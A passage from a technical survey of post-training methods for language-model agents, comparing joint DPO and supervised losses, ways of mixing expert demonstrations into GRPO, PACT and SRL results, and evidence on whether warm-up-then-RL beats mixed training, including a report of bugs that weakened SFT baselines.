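| DPO | −44.0 → −51.1 | −40.6 → −132.6 |
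| DPO with the supervised term | −43.6 → −3.1 | −40.4 → −28.7 |

Plain DPO produced the better agent even though it made the preferred action less likely. The supervised term made both the preferred action and the rejected one more likely, and the rejected one was the repeated call that training was supposed to discourage.

The winners probably explain the difference from IPR. IPR takes its winners from successful expert trajectories, whereas DeLoop uses the agent's next call that was not a repeat, often from an attempt that failed, so there was little reason to learn them closely. Chen and Yuille's winners were also expert actions, and their agent likewise did worse without the term.

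The weight of the supervised term also matters. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a 200-token winner, Pang and colleagues' loss initially pushes up the winner's log-probability with a weight of 0.05 from DPO and 0.005 from the supervised term. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows and falls below the supervised weight once the margin passes about 3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that a fixed supervised weight increasingly dominates the update in this way and can lead to overfitting. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for chat models and found 0.03 best.

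These numbers transfer between methods only if the losses treat length the same way. IPR's supervised term, as printed, is not divided by length, so its weight is 1 from the start, compared with at most 0.25 from each DPO term. On that reading, IPR is mostly imitation, with a weaker push away from the agent's mistakes.

This may also explain part of the collapse on InterCodeSQL. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, so removing the largest term from a loss does not shrink the updates in proportion. Xiong and colleagues searched learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, which are 20 to 100 times OPTIMA's rate for DPO. If they kept the same rate for the ablation, it may have been far too high for the two DPO terms alone. ETO improved its agents without any supervised term, at a much lower learning rate than it used for cloning.

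### Where these methods fit

Joint training suits teams that already have logs of successful and failed attempts at the same tasks. Both the supervised and DPO terms can use these logs, so a developer can try several loss weights and learning rates without running the environment again. This helps when each attempt involves a slow simulator or a live website. But old logs become less useful as the agent improves, because they contain mistakes it no longer makes.

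Step rewards are harder to justify when the environment is slow to run. IPR has to return the environment to each intermediate state and run about ten scoring continuations per turn. For 1,624 WebShop tasks of about five turns each, that is roughly 80,000 partial attempts in the first round. WebShop is fast enough for this to be practical, and three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 for ETO and 1 for cloning. In slower environments, a developer can leave out step-level DPO and keep the other two terms, or train a model to predict the step rewards. OPTIMA avoids the problem because its environment is another copy of the model.

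The supervised term is most useful when few actions are correct. An agent can write countless different SQL queries, but only a few return the right records, so the probability that DPO takes away from one wrong query will mostly go to other wrong queries. Xiong and colleagues include the term for this reason, and removing it hurt performance most on InterCodeSQL. If many different actions work, as when an agent only has to stop repeating itself, plain DPO from a competent starting model may be enough.

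## Mixing expert demonstrations into policy-gradient training

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves. A warm-up can make successes more common, but it ends before anyone knows which tasks the model will still fail, and it can teach habits that hinder later training. Several methods therefore keep using expert demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Most were developed for mathematical reasoning, but two, PACT and Supervised Reinforcement Learning, also have results on agent tasks.

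Both problems appear in mathematics. When Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning alone on problems it could rarely solve, its training reward collapsed to zero. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems with outlined solutions. Its average score on four competition benchmarks fell from 24.6 to 16.3, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 17.4. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage left the score almost unchanged, at 24.5.

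### Expert solutions among the rollouts

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, adds an expert's solution to the GRPO group. The model makes seven attempts at each problem, and a stored solution from DeepSeek-R1 is the eighth. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of all eight, without the usual division by the standard deviation.

If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125, so the update is mostly imitation. If six of the seven are right, the expert's solution and the six right answers get +0.125 each, and the wrong one gets −0.875. The demonstration therefore matters less as the model improves, and there is no schedule to tune.

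The model did not sample the expert's tokens, so GRPO's probability ratio should divide the model's probability of writing each token by the expert's. Yan and colleagues instead set the denominator to 1, which lets them use stored solutions without recomputing probabilities or reconciling two models' tokenisers. The ratio is then $p$, the model's probability of writing the token, and the gradient of $\log p$ has weight $pA$, where $A$ is the advantage. A token that the model would write 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the weight it would have in supervised training, even though it may be what the model needs to learn.

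In the mathematics experiments, this version improved quickly and then levelled off at about the same score as reinforcement learning alone. Its entropy also fell faster, because the updates mainly reinforced expert tokens that the model already favoured. LUFFY corrects this by replacing $p$ with a shaping function:

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+\kappa},\qquad \text{gradient weight}=\frac{\kappa\,p}{(p+\kappa)^2}\,A$$

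Yan and colleagues set $\kappa=0.1$. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a separate reproduction that settled on the same value after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

The table shows the weight on the gradient of $\log p$ for an expert token with an advantage of 1. The last column is for CHORD, a method from Wenhao Zhang and colleagues that adds a supervised loss to reinforcement learning and weights each expert token by $p(1-p)$.

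| Model's probability $p$ | Supervised loss | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With shaping, a token to which the model assigns 1% probability gets almost as much weight as one at 90%. Much less likely tokens still get little weight, which limits how much an expert's odd phrasing can influence the model. With LUFFY, Llama's reward rose steadily on the hard problems where reinforcement learning alone had collapsed.

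### Imitating only the unsolved tasks

ReLIFT (Lu Ma et al., 2025) alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, problems that the model fails on every attempt go into a buffer with expert solutions. When the buffer is full, the model takes a supervised step on its contents, then reinforcement learning resumes. Each step uses either the ordinary GRPO loss or the ordinary supervised loss, so expert tokens have no importance weights.

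HPT (hybrid post-training) makes the choice separately for each problem in a batch. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, let the model answer each problem eight times and compute $P$, the share of correct answers. With a threshold $g$, the loss for that problem is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P\le g\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if } P>g\end{cases}$$

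They used $g=0$ for Qwen models and $g=2/8$ for Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at mathematics. Suppose a batch contains four problems:

| Problem | Correct answers | Update with $g=0$ | Update with $g=2/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 8 | Imitate the expert's solution | Imitate the expert's solution |
| B | 1 of 8 | GRPO: +2.65 for the correct answer, −0.38 for each wrong one | Imitate the expert's solution |
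| C | 4 of 8 | GRPO: +1 for each correct answer, −1 for each wrong one | The same |
| D | 8 of 8 | GRPO, but every advantage is 0 | The same |

Plain GRPO would learn nothing from problems A and D. The gate makes A useful and leaves D alone, since the model has no need to copy an expert on a problem it always solves. At the higher threshold, the model also imitates the expert on B and ignores its own correct answer. (Lv and colleagues write that one correct answer is enough for GRPO at $g=1/8$, but by their formula it takes two.)

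On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 41.9 with $g=0$, 38.7 with $g=1/8$ and 39.0 with $g=2/8$, so more imitation did not help. The share of supervised updates started high and settled at a low level as the model improved. It stayed high for longer in the 1.5B model than in the 7B model.

Lv and colleagues also tried replacing the supervised loss with LUFFY's loss on the expert's solution. The average fell from 41.9 to 38.1, and a mixture of both losses scored 40.3. The supervised loss likely did better because the gate already restricts imitation to problems the model cannot solve. The expert's solutions to these problems probably contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and only the supervised loss gives these tokens full weight.

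### Entropy weights, prefixes and averaged updates

SRFT, from Yuqian Fu and colleagues (2025), uses both signals in every step. The expert's solution contributes a supervised loss and also a reinforcement learning loss, with its advantage computed in a mixed group as in LUFFY. The model's own attempts contribute a further reinforcement learning loss. The policy's entropy $H$ adjusts the balance:

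$$w_{\text{SFT}}\propto e^{-H},\qquad w_{\text{own}}\propto e^{H}$$

Here $w_{\text{SFT}}$ multiplies the supervised loss and $w_{\text{own}}$ multiplies the loss on the model's own correct answers. If entropy rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the first weight falls by a factor of 2.7 and the second rises by the same factor, so the expert demonstrations have less influence when the model is uncertain. Entropy is only a rough guide, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

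Prefix-RFT, from Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest. GRPO then groups the completed answer with the model's unaided attempts and applies the answer's advantage to the continuation and to the prefix tokens where the model is most uncertain. The prefixes get shorter as training goes on.

Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.4% of the time, so eight attempts have a 3% chance of including a success. If the expert supplies the first four steps, the model succeeds 16% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises to 75%. An earlier method, R³, similarly starts the model near the end of a demonstration and gradually moves the starting point backwards.

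Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compute the two updates in parallel. From the same parameters $\theta$, one optimiser proposes a change $\Delta_{\text{RL}}$ from a batch of rollouts and another proposes $\Delta_{\text{SFT}}$ from a batch of demonstrations. The new parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{RL}}+\Delta_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

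The tests used a 1-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. With one demonstration per problem, parallel averaging gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32). It also preserved the model's other abilities, whereas every method with a separate supervised stage lowered scores on general benchmarks by 5 to 8 points. But it did worse on a single attempt than either reinforcement learning or supervised training alone, a serious drawback for a deployed agent, which often gets only one attempt. A high pass@32 might still make the model a good starting point for more reinforcement learning, since GRPO needs occasional successes.

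Many of these papers report gains over a separate warm-up, but according to Bansal and colleagues, Alexis Limozin and colleagues found in a re-run that several of those warm-ups were unfairly weak.

### Hazards in a combined update

Importance weights work poorly when the expert and the model differ. In principle, the weight for a whole solution is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the ratio averages 0.9 over 2,000 tokens, the product is about $10^{-92}$, so the solution would have almost no effect. LUFFY avoids this by applying a separate ratio to each token, but that ignores how unlikely the model was to reach that point in the solution by itself. Setting the expert's probability to 1 adds another error, since a token the expert wrote with a probability of 0.5 should have twice the weight it receives.

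Yan and colleagues prove that importance-weighted training converges, but the proof assumes clipped weights, and their algorithm does not clip expert tokens. Imitating the expert changed the model so quickly that the usual clipping more often affected tokens the model generated itself. Removing the clipping from those tokens too improved the results.

Imitation can also overwhelm the reward. In one comparison, Yan and colleagues added an ordinary supervised loss on the expert's solution to reinforcement learning. The combination averaged 40.1 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 44.1 for supervised training alone. The model copied the expert's style too rigidly and wrote excessively long answers. A fixed supervised loss keeps pulling the model towards the expert's wording even when all the model's own answers are correct and GRPO supplies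 no gradient. LUFFY and HPT both stop imitating in that case.

The supervised and GRPO losses can affect training unequally even when their coefficients are equal. In their published equations, Lv and colleagues average the supervised loss over tokens but sum the GRPO loss over the tokens in each answer. Each token of a 4,000-token expert solution to problem A would then have a weight of 0.00025, while each token of the correct answer to problem B would have a weight of 0.33. Their code may normalise the losses differently, but anyone reimplementing such a method should measure the size of both gradients.

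The two kinds of training also suit different learning rates. Yan and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$ for separate supervised training and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. If both share one rate, it may be high enough to damage the model during reinforcement learning or too low to change it much during imitation. Lv and colleagues chose an intermediate rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for HPT.

Multiplying the supervised loss by a constant may not solve this, because optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. In an alternating scheme, that measure carries over from one phase to the next. If a parameter's gradient is usually 0.01 in reinforcement learning and a single supervised batch produces a gradient of 1, then with a common Adam setting ($\beta_2=0.999$), the following reinforcement learning updates shrink to about 30% of their former size and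 take more than 1,000 steps to recover to half.

Separate optimisers, as in parallel averaging, prevent this interference but do not balance the two updates. Bansal and colleagues used learning rates of $4\times10^{-5}$ for supervised training and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning when they ran the two methods separately. With those rates, Adam's supervised updates would be roughly 40 times as large as its reinforcement learning updates, so a plain average would be mostly imitation.

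### From single answers to agents

Expert trajectories are harder to reuse when the model acts in an environment. LUFFY would need to mask the observations in the expert's trajectory and compare it with rollouts from the same starting state. Prefix-RFT would have to repeat the expert's actions to restore the environment before the agent takes over, which is easy in a simulator but risky on a live website, where an action might place an order. HPT would need a definition of failure for tasks with partial credit. HPT also saves no rollouts, because the agent must finish all its attempts before the gate is applied.

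All of these methods depend on an expert who can solve tasks the agent cannot. As in behaviour cloning, complete expert trajectories do not show the agent how to recover from its own mistakes. Expert prefixes help somewhat, because the agent continues from them on its own and receives a reward for the result.

### PACT: expert trajectories as context for the update

*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that answer questions by calling tools over as many as ten turns. The agent makes eight attempts at each task with only the prompt, as it would after deployment, so that it doesn't come to depend on expert trajectories. These trajectories guide the update afterwards, in two ways.

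First, PACT places the expert's trajectory $e^*$, without its final answer, in front of the agent's attempt when it computes the probability ratio for GRPO:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_k\mid e^*,x_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_k\mid e^*,x_{<k})}$$

The attempt and its advantages stay the same. The update makes the agent's successful actions more likely and its unsuccessful ones less likely when the context includes a worked solution. The agent uses the same weights when it acts without that solution, so the hope is that the improvement carries over. Du, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio does not correct for the solution being absent from the context during sampling, and they treat this loss as an auxiliary objective.

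Second, PACT adds a supervised loss on parts of the expert's trajectory. At first the agent imitates most of the reasoning in each turn, up to the point where the expert starts to spell out the tool call. The imitated part of the reasoning then shrinks to nothing in five stages, always ending at a natural break. The agent imitates complete tool calls throughout, but their weight in the loss falls from 0.8 towards 0.2. PACT averages the losses for reasoning and tool calls separately, so long reasoning does not outweigh short calls.

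For each task, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-z)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL with trace}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}\big)+z\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

where $z$ is 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. In other words, about 40% of tasks receive ordinary reinforcement learning, which keeps the agent from relying on a trace it will not have later.

The paper motivates the two uses of the trace with an imaginary agent that first writes a trace and then acts with it in view. Its probability $\tilde P$ of producing an attempt $e$ is a sum over all possible traces, so keeping only the expert's trace gives a lower bound:

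$$\log\tilde P(e\mid u)\ge\log p_\theta(e^*\mid u)+\log P_\theta(e\mid u,e^*)$$

The supervised loss raises the first term, and the trace-conditioned loss raises the second for successful attempts. This is only an intuition, because the real agent acts without writing such a trace first.

### PACT's results

Du, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 2,099 tasks, mostly with demonstrations from Qwen3-235B. They tested the models on new tasks from the same source (FTRL) and on two other benchmarks, BFCL and ToolHop. FTRL's score combines the share of sub-questions solved with the efficiency of the tool calls. The BFCL score is the average of its multi-turn, search and memory test scores.

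The baselines did not include SFT followed by GRPO. The closest was SFT followed by MatchTIR, a GRPO-style method that rewards correct tool calls as well as the final answer. PACT uses the same rewards, so MatchTIR is a fairer comparison than the plain GRPO baseline, which rewards only the final answer. Another baseline, OPSD, trains the student on its own rollouts, guided by a teacher that has extra information.

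| Method | FTRL, 4B | BFCL, 4B | ToolHop, 4B | Average, 4B | Average, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6 | 17.3 | 31.9 | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| SFT | 24.7 | 13.2 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
| GRPO | 30.8 | 15.5 | 34.5 | 26.9 | 17.2 |
| CHORD | 29.9 | 16.7 | 37.7 | 28.1 | 17.7 |
| OPSD | 27.6 | 16.2 | 43.8 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| MatchTIR | 31.6 | 18.8 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| SFT, then MatchTIR | 32.0 | 18.3 | 47.3 | 32.6 | 20.3 |
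| PACT | 36.6 | 21.3 | 49.6 | 35.8 | 23.1 |

PACT scored highest on every benchmark at both model sizes, and it kept its lead over MatchTIR when the smaller models trained for twice as long. Its lead over the sequential baseline is harder to interpret, because that baseline's supervised stage made the model worse before reinforcement learning began. The supervised stage used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, well below the $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$ used in other agent warm-ups, and nothing suggests that Du, Luo and colleagues tuned it. A better warm-up might have narrowed PACT's lead.

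The ablations suggest that the two uses of the trace work best together. These runs used the 4B model and left out the 40% share of ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Training | FTRL | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the trace | 31.9 | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning plus the supervised loss | 30.2 | 19.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the trace, plus the supervised loss | 33.2 | 20.4 |

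Adding the supervised loss to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the FTRL score, as it did in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments. But the same loss improved results on both benchmarks when the trace was in the context.

Training with an incomplete trace gave lower scores than training with none. When Du, Luo and colleagues removed the tool responses from the context, the scores fell to 25.9 on FTRL and 14.9 on BFCL, below those for ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the reasoning had a similar effect on FTRL. They also trained one partly trained agent for a single iteration with a trace from the same task, a trace from another task or no trace. The matching trace gave the best FTRL score, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, which suggests that the trace's content matters, not just the longer input.

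The way imitation is phased out also affects the score. Shortening the reasoning at natural breaks scored 33.2 on FTRL. Keeping all of it scored 30.6, and trimming about 4% of its original length at each update, wherever the cut fell, scored 29.9. Trimming tool calls in the same way scored 28.8, probably because the model learns little about valid arguments from half a call.

The size of these effects is uncertain because Du, Luo and colleagues ran each evaluation once and do not report variation between training seeds. One of their comparisons suggests that this variation could be large. In the version without the trace in the context, introducing the 40% share only removes the supervised loss from those tasks, yet the BFCL score fell from 19.4 to 16.5 while the FTRL score rose from 30.2 to 31.9. Differences of a point or two in the ablations could easily be noise. PACT's lead over MatchTIR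 is more convincing because it appears on three benchmarks and two model sizes.

PACT also benefits from a stronger teacher. On 1,096 tasks that both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B could solve, PACT beat the sequential baseline on FTRL by 2.9 points with demonstrations from Qwen3-235B, but by only 0.9 points with those from Qwen3-8B.

### Rewarding resemblance to the expert

Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), from Deng and colleagues, has no supervised loss. It turns imitation into a reward. For each step of an expert trajectory, the model sees the task and the expert's earlier steps, writes its own reasoning and then proposes an action. The reward measures how closely the text of that action matches the expert's:

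$$r=\frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the amount of text in matching blocks and $T$ is the combined length of the two actions. Output in the wrong format scores −1. GRPO then compares several proposals for the same step. The comparison excludes the reasoning, so the model can develop its own.

In the earlier shopping example, the agent should have chosen an option with "click[3pcs]" but wrote "click[buy now]". The commands have 11 and 14 characters and share 7, so the mistake earns $14/25=0.56$. A proposal that matches the expert exactly earns 1, so GRPO still favours the right action. However, the reward only measures how similar the text is. Two shell commands that do the same job can share few characters, while a single wrong character can ruin a command that scores almost 1.

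SRL provides a learning signal even when the model never completes the task, and it does not need a running environment. Deng and colleagues chose it for software engineering because running code and checking patches is slow. But the model still trains only on the expert's histories, as in behaviour cloning.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was trained on 5,000 successful trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 134,000 steps in total. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved. SWE-Gym-7B is a supervised agent built on the same base model.

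| Model | Given the right files | Finding the files itself |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Gym-7B | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| SRL | 14.8 | 8.6 |

SRL solved about twice as many problems as SWE-Gym-7B, although all these scores are very low by current standards. SWE-Gym-7B also learned from different demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Deng and colleagues do not compare SRL with supervised training on the same 5,000 trajectories, with GRPO, or with SFT followed by GRPO on this task. The test was also less interactive than the training data, because it used a fixed procedure that finds the relevant files and then writes a patch, instead of letting the agent explore freely over many turns.

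The mathematics experiments have better controls. SRL raised the average on the same four benchmarks from 24.6 to 27.6, whereas supervised training had reduced it to 16.3. Comparing whole solutions instead of single steps gave 25.9. Much of the benefit depended on discarding groups with nearly equal rewards, since SRL scored only 24.7 without this filter. Ordinary reinforcement learning after SRL brought the average to 28.3, so SRL may be most useful as a replacement for the supervised warm-up. Deng and colleagues report no such second stage for the software agent.

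## Testing whether one order is better

Researchers disagree about whether imitation should end before preference or reinforcement learning begins. Two theoretical papers argue that separate stages undo each other's gains. In several experiments, however, a carefully run sequence beat methods that mix the two training signals. Almost all of this evidence comes from chat, sentence classification and mathematics, where the model writes a single answer, so it applies to multi-turn agents only indirectly.

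### A proof that sequential training can fail

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, judged a model by a weighted average of its DPO and supervised losses:

$$f_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the DPO loss counts. They prove that for some datasets, a sequential run of $T$ steps of DPO and then $T$ steps of supervised training always ends at least a fixed amount above the lowest possible value of $f_\lambda$, however large $T$ is. This order is the reverse of a warm-up.

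Their proof uses a model with one parameter, one preference pair and one demonstration. The losses are

$$f_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO always pushes $\theta$ down and supervised training always pushes it up. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$:

| $\theta$ | DPO loss | Supervised loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
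| −15 | 0.08 | 7.50 | 3.79 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 |

Suppose training starts at $\theta=0$. A long DPO stage moves $\theta$ well below −10, where the supervised loss is steep. Supervised training then moves $\theta$ back at least as far, so $\theta$ ends at zero or above, and the average loss stays more than 0.25 above its minimum. More training steps do not help because they lengthen both stages.

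Fernando and colleagues' alternating algorithm, ALRIGHT, makes a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ at each step and a supervised update otherwise, so on average it follows the gradient of $f_\lambda$. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, its expected distance from the minimum after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. Increasing $T$ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces that bound about sixfold.

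Both theorems assume that the model scores each output with a linear function of fixed, bounded features and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. This makes both losses convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A real language model fits this description only if the developer trains only its output layer. The lower bound shows that bad datasets exist, but not that they are common. The example is nearly symmetric, so a similar result probably holds when supervised training comes first, but the theorem does not cover that order.

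Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on instruction-following data and human preferences between chat answers, with supervised training first in the sequential runs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers from ALRIGHT, the alternating method, to reference answers from the preference dataset 86–88% of the time, depending on $\lambda$. It preferred the sequential models' answers to the reference answers 57–66% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the differences were under three points and not always in ALRIGHT's favour. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while alternating took almost no extra time.

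The gap in preferences is large, but the sequential baseline may have been weak. All the training used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, whereas ETO, for example, set its DPO rate to a tenth of its cloning rate. Fernando and colleagues also do not report how results varied between seeds. In a smaller experiment with supervised training first, the sequential runs ended with a better DPO loss but a worse supervised loss than the alternating ones, so a developer who cared only about the DPO objective would have chosen the sequential model.

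### Two theorems about forgetting

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, analyse reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Their theorem for a supervised warm-up assumes that the warmed-up model matches the distribution of demonstrations perfectly, and that reinforcement learning then reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The supervised loss afterwards is its old value plus

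$$C(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\log Z(u)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{D}}\,r(u,e)\Big]\ge 0$$

where $Z(u)$ is the normalising constant from the exact solution. The sign follows from Jensen's inequality, but there is a simpler reason. A model that matches the data perfectly already has the lowest possible supervised loss, so any change either raises the loss or leaves it the same.

This loss can rise while the model improves. Suppose half of the demonstrations for a task use an approach that scores 1 and the other half use one that scores 0. The cloned model copies this split, so it succeeds 50% of the time and has a supervised loss of 0.69. With $\beta=0.5$, ideal reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 88% and its supervised loss to 1.13. The loss rises because the model has become less likely to reproduce the bad demonstrations. If every demonstration had scored 1,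 $C(\beta)$ would be zero, because the cloned model would already succeed every time.

The other theorem covers supervised training *after* reinforcement learning, as happens in an alternating scheme. It concludes that the reward must fall, but this follows largely from two assumptions: the supervised stage changes the policy by at least some minimum amount, and the policy starts at a local maximum of the reward, where every such change lowers the reward. A policy trained with a KL penalty usually isn't at such a maximum, because the penalty keeps it near the reference model even when moving further away would raise the reward. In the example above, supervised training on only the successful demonstrations could raise the success rate from 88% towards 100%.

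Without assuming a maximum, Niu and colleagues prove only that a supervised update moving the policy by a KL divergence of at most $B$ can raise the expected reward by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. For $B=0.02$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the limit is 0.2, so the bound does not rule out a useful improvement.

They tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B with CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences that the model must classify as grammatical or not. When GRPO followed two epochs of supervised training, the supervised loss on test sentences quickly rose above its level before any fine-tuning. In the reverse order, supervised training lowered the reward that GRPO had achieved. The final model classified about 67% of sentences correctly, compared with about 69% before fine-tuning.

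This confirms that each stage can damage the previous stage's objective, but it does not show that joint training would work better, because the experiment has no joint run. For the usual order, Niu and colleagues report the supervised loss but not the accuracy, so the model may have improved at the task even as its loss rose. The scores for the reverse order are also hard to interpret, because about 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical and always answering "acceptable" would do about as well as either model.

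### Two bugs in the supervised baselines

Many methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning are well regarded because they beat SFT followed by RL in published comparisons. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software bugs had weakened the supervised models in several of those comparisons.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch does not fit in memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. Developers can save more memory by keeping the optimiser on the CPU, in which case the program has to copy the gradients there from the GPU. From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradients and gave no error message. If a batch of 64 demonstrations ran as eight micro-batches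 of eight, each update used only eight of the 64. The bug affected several frameworks built on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, when they kept the optimiser on the CPU.

The other bug was that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. They should have divided the total loss by the total number of tokens the model should learn. If one mini-batch has 100 such tokens and another has 900, each mini-batch gets half the weight, so a token in the smaller one counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one. The same error occurred when several GPUs each averaged their own share of the data.

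Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed in turn. The table gives average scores over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Supervised training | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Independent implementation in verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

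The close match with verl, a separate framework, is good evidence that the fixes are right. The mixed methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug lowered only the baselines' scores.

SRFT's baseline had a different problem, because it was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than the others and a batch size twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated the supervised run, it scored 48.3 with these settings and 53.8 with the usual ones, which reduced SRFT's lead over supervised training from 7.6 points to 2.1.

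### How the corrected sequence compares

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues used the same 46,000 problems as the mixed methods, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They trained on these solutions for three epochs and then ran 500 steps of GRPO. The mathematics column averages six tests, one of which was not in the bug experiment. The last column averages ARC-Challenge and GPQA, which are science tests, and MMLU-Pro.

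| Method | Origin of the score | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Corrected, three seeds | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | Corrected, three seeds | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | Corrected, three seeds | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | Re-run, one seed | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| LUFFY | Original paper | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | Re-run, one seed | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Original paper | 51.8 | 58.4 |
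| HPT | Original paper | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | Original paper | 53.2 | 62.5 |

The full sequence beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points in mathematics. Supervised training alone beat LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and the re-run of ReLIFT.

The gap was much larger with Llama 3.1 8B, which saw far less mathematics in pre-training. The full sequence averaged 43.7 over five tests, compared with 33.9 for supervised training alone and 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed method. After the warm-up, Llama solved about 60% of its training problems at the start of reinforcement learning. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues argue that under a mixed method, the model must learn new mathematics while also being refined with a reward that it rarely earns, whereas the warm-up lets it learn the mathematics first.

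They also estimated that the 50-step version needed $3.63\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, two-thirds of them for supervised training, compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. The 50-step version beat both in mathematics with less compute, using a learning rate for reinforcement learning five times higher than in the full run. By the same formula, the 500-step version needs about $14.5\times10^{19}$ operations, more than twice as many as LUFFY, so its 3.8-point lead was not measured at equal compute.

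In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in separate experiments. They describe a model's highest possible score as its score after supervised training plus its "plasticity", the most that reinforcement learning can then add. In their tests, methods that used both kinds of training at once were less stable and stopped improving too early.

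### Evidence still in favour of mixing

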